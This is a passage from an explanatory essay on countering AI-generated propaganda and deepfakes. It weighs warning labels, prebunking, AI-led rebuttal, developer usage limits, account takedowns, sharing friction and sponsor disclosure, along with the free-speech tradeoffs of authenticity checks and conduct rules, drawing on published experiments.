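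Warnings on videos have larger effects, as the experiments on flagged deepfakes showed, but they also change beliefs about the video more than beliefs about its subject. The published statistics from the first hit-and-run experiment by Spearing and colleagues imply that the warning raised participants' belief that the video was a deepfake by about 1.2 standard deviations and lowered their belief in the politician's guilt by about 0.76.

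Participants in that experiment were also warned that the content was probably false, whereas Article 50 only requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or altered content. A true report with an AI reconstruction of a crash gets the same label as an invented crash. The legal label is therefore more like the label in the text experiment than the warnings in the deepfake experiments, and it may reduce persuasion less than the deepfake results suggest.

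Spearing and colleagues cite several studies in which general warnings about deepfakes gave little or no help in spotting fakes and often reduced trust in real and fake content alike. In the earlier example of 950 genuine and 50 fake videos, a warning that makes a viewer doubt one video in ten, whether real or fake, produces 95 needless doubts and 5 useful ones. Such a warning could do more good than harm only if believing a fake is far more harmful than doubting a real video.

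A general warning can be more useful alongside a correction. Spearing and colleagues describe an experiment with a misleading AI-written article. Telling readers that generative AI makes mistakes didn't reduce the article's influence, but combining the warning with a later correction eliminated it.

Partial labelling creates another problem, because people may assume that unlabelled media has been verified. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried a warning, people rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than they did when no headlines carried warnings. If reputable companies label their deepfakes and propagandists don't, the propagandists' work could gain credibility in the same way.

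### Preparing people for manipulation and answering it

Psychological inoculation, also called prebunking, targets how persuasive a message is rather than how genuine it seems. People learn about a manipulative technique, such as blaming one group for a complex problem, and see a harmless example before they encounter real attempts to use it.

In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested short animated videos of this kind. Some ran as adverts on YouTube, in a field experiment with about 22,600 users. When asked within a day to identify the technique in a sample post, people who had seen the video did about 5 per cent better on average than those who hadn't. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues later found that text and video lessons could still have an effect after a month, and that reminders helped the effect last.

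People who can recognise a persuasive technique in a test may still be persuaded by a good film. The lessons work by helping people notice attempts to persuade them, and people absorbed in a story have little reason to look for such attempts. Inoculation may also have the same side effect as general warnings. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on inoculation games in 2023 and concluded that players had mostly become more willing to call any news false, without getting better at telling true from false.

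Factual rebuttal can do more when it answers a person's own reasons for a belief. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with an AI model that argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still as low two months later. The fact-check of the fake Pelosi speech reduced belief in the video but did not repair Pelosi's reputation. Rebuttal may work better on a claim about events than on a feeling about a person, but this is only a guess because the two experiments differ in many ways.

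There is little evidence for answering a harmful story with a counter-story. In 2020, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues compared corrections told as stories with plain corrections and found no general advantage for the stories. Stories can still help through their content, for example by naming the real culprit when a bare denial would leave the event unexplained. To test counter-stories against modern propaganda, researchers would need to show people an emotional AI video, follow it with a counter-story, a factual correction or nothing, and measure attitudes some weeks later.

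### What AI developers can restrict

Developers can refuse to help with political persuasion or close the accounts of people who use their models for influence operations. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, prohibited political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. In May 2024 the company reported that it had shut down five covert influence operations, none of which seemed to have gained much of an audience through its services. This is a reason to act early, but it also means that closing the accounts probably prevented little persuasion.

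DC Weekly's output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level with OpenAI's software. As a rough estimate, successfully blocking its access and returning output to the earlier level would have removed 58 per cent of the articles (1 − 1/2.4), but perhaps not the planted story about the Ukrainian president's yachts. Operators can also switch to an open model that no developer supervises.

A developer could instead make its chatbots less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that limiting an AI to human speed and message length reduced its effect on opinions by 4.2 points, or about 30 per cent. Labelling AI text, by comparison, had no detectable effect. Among participants who at first opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the unrestricted AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

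Short, slow replies would also make a chatbot worse at explaining a tax form or talking somebody out of a conspiracy theory. To avoid this, a developer would have to apply the limit only to political persuasion, which the developer would then need to define. A user who asks for the best arguments for rent control may be a propagandist, a student or an undecided voter.

Asking for accuracy may be easier to justify. Errors didn't seem to make chatbots more persuasive in the earlier experiments, so a developer could reduce the number of falsehoods people pick up without making its model less useful. The model could still change a great many minds.

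### Limits on accounts, sharing and paid reach

Platforms can target repetition and apparent agreement by removing networks of fake accounts. Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Stefan McCabe and colleagues found in 2024 that misinformation then fell among both the removed users and people who had followed them. Twitter acted during a national crisis, so other causes could explain some of the fall. Many of the removed accounts also belonged to real people with sincere views, not to fake networks.

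Reducing the audience for content doesn't always measurably change opinions. For three months around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook users who had agreed to take part. These users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about the news, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

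This experiment is a reason not to read too much into the 50 per cent in the model. Halving the audience halves the effect of a message, but if that effect is close to zero, halving it prevents little harm. But the experiment removed good reporting along with the bad and left everyone else's feed unchanged, so it can't show what would happen if a whole country saw less of one false story.

Belief in a claim rises most when a person first encounters it, so platforms should reduce belief more by limiting how many new people see any version of the claim through recommendations than by limiting its total views.

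Friction slows people down before they share. Its simplest form is a prompt to think about accuracy. In 2022, Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 of their experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that such prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by about 10 per cent. This effect can compound. If a post spreads from friend to friend and each step produces 10 per cent fewer shares, 59 per cent of the usual number remain after five steps (0.9⁵). The gain is smaller for posts that people see mainly because an algorithm recommends them. People may also stop noticing a prompt that appears every day.

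Since October 2025, a separate EU regulation has required political adverts to name their sponsor so that the audience knows who is paying. Google and Meta responded by no longer selling political advertising in the EU, which cut paid reach far more than a label would have. Small parties and charities also lost a cheap way to reach voters, while wealthy campaigns can buy advertising elsewhere. There is little evidence on how much naming the sponsor alone reduces persuasion by AI-made political adverts, and any effect may fade if people remember the message but forget who paid for it.

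### The case for shifting effort away from authenticity

There is a strong case for spending less on checks of origin when the concern is mass persuasion. In the notes that X users wrote on misleading posts, real media with false captions easily outnumbered AI media. Labels on AI text have shown no effect on how persuasive it is, and flagged videos still have some of their persuasive effect. Propagandists can also avoid the marks that honest companies apply, so much of the burden falls on people who weren't deceiving anyone.

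The main objection to shifting mitigations towards stories and opinions concerns free speech. A government can ask whether software made an image without deciding whether the image's message is right. If it tries to suppress a "harmful narrative" about immigration, it has to decide which accounts of immigration are acceptable, and it may well choose those that favour the government. Companies have similar power over what people see, with less public control. Harmful stories are also hard to define. *The Birth of a Nation* was propaganda against Black Americans, but a rule against films that make an audience dislike a group would also cover honest films about war crimes.

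Checks on origin are less neutral than this objection implies. To apply Article 50, officials may have to decide whether a video would mislead its audience, whether its satire is obvious and whether an article concerns a matter of public interest. The European Commission's explanation of "truthful" includes factual correctness. Laws that go beyond disclosure meet more resistance. After the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election media on free-speech grounds in October 2024. A machine-readable mark raises few of these problems because it applies to true and false content alike, but it also does the least to change what people believe.

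Governments and platforms can act on conduct rather than content. They can remove a hundred accounts because one operator runs them all, regardless of what the accounts post about Ukraine. They can require an advertiser to disclose who paid for an advert without judging what it claims. These rules address deception about who is speaking and how many people agree. They would have applied to DC Weekly's invented journalists even if every article had been accurate.

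Conduct rules are also hard to enforce fairly, because activists who agree to post the same slogan at noon can look much like a network of fake accounts. Requiring proof of identity may expose dissidents who have good reason to hide, and operators can get around the rules by paying real people to post under their own names. Unless platforms publish their criteria, show outside researchers the evidence behind large removals and allow appeals, users will have to trust that political bias played no part.

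Rules on conduct also do not cover sincere supporters who make and share propaganda without pay. If they openly post an AI cartoon of a politician they despise, they have not faked a recording or hidden who they are. The cartoon may still spread contempt or an unfair view of a whole group. Opponents can answer it and platforms can decline to recommend it, but a rule that forbids it would have to judge the opinion it expresses.

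The case for shifting effort away from authenticity is much weaker for fraud and fabricated evidence. A bank needs to know who is asking for the money, and a court needs to know where a recording came from, and neither has to assess anyone's politics to find out. Provenance records may become more valuable here as fakes improve, because a judge who can no longer trust how a video looks will need another reason to believe a real one.
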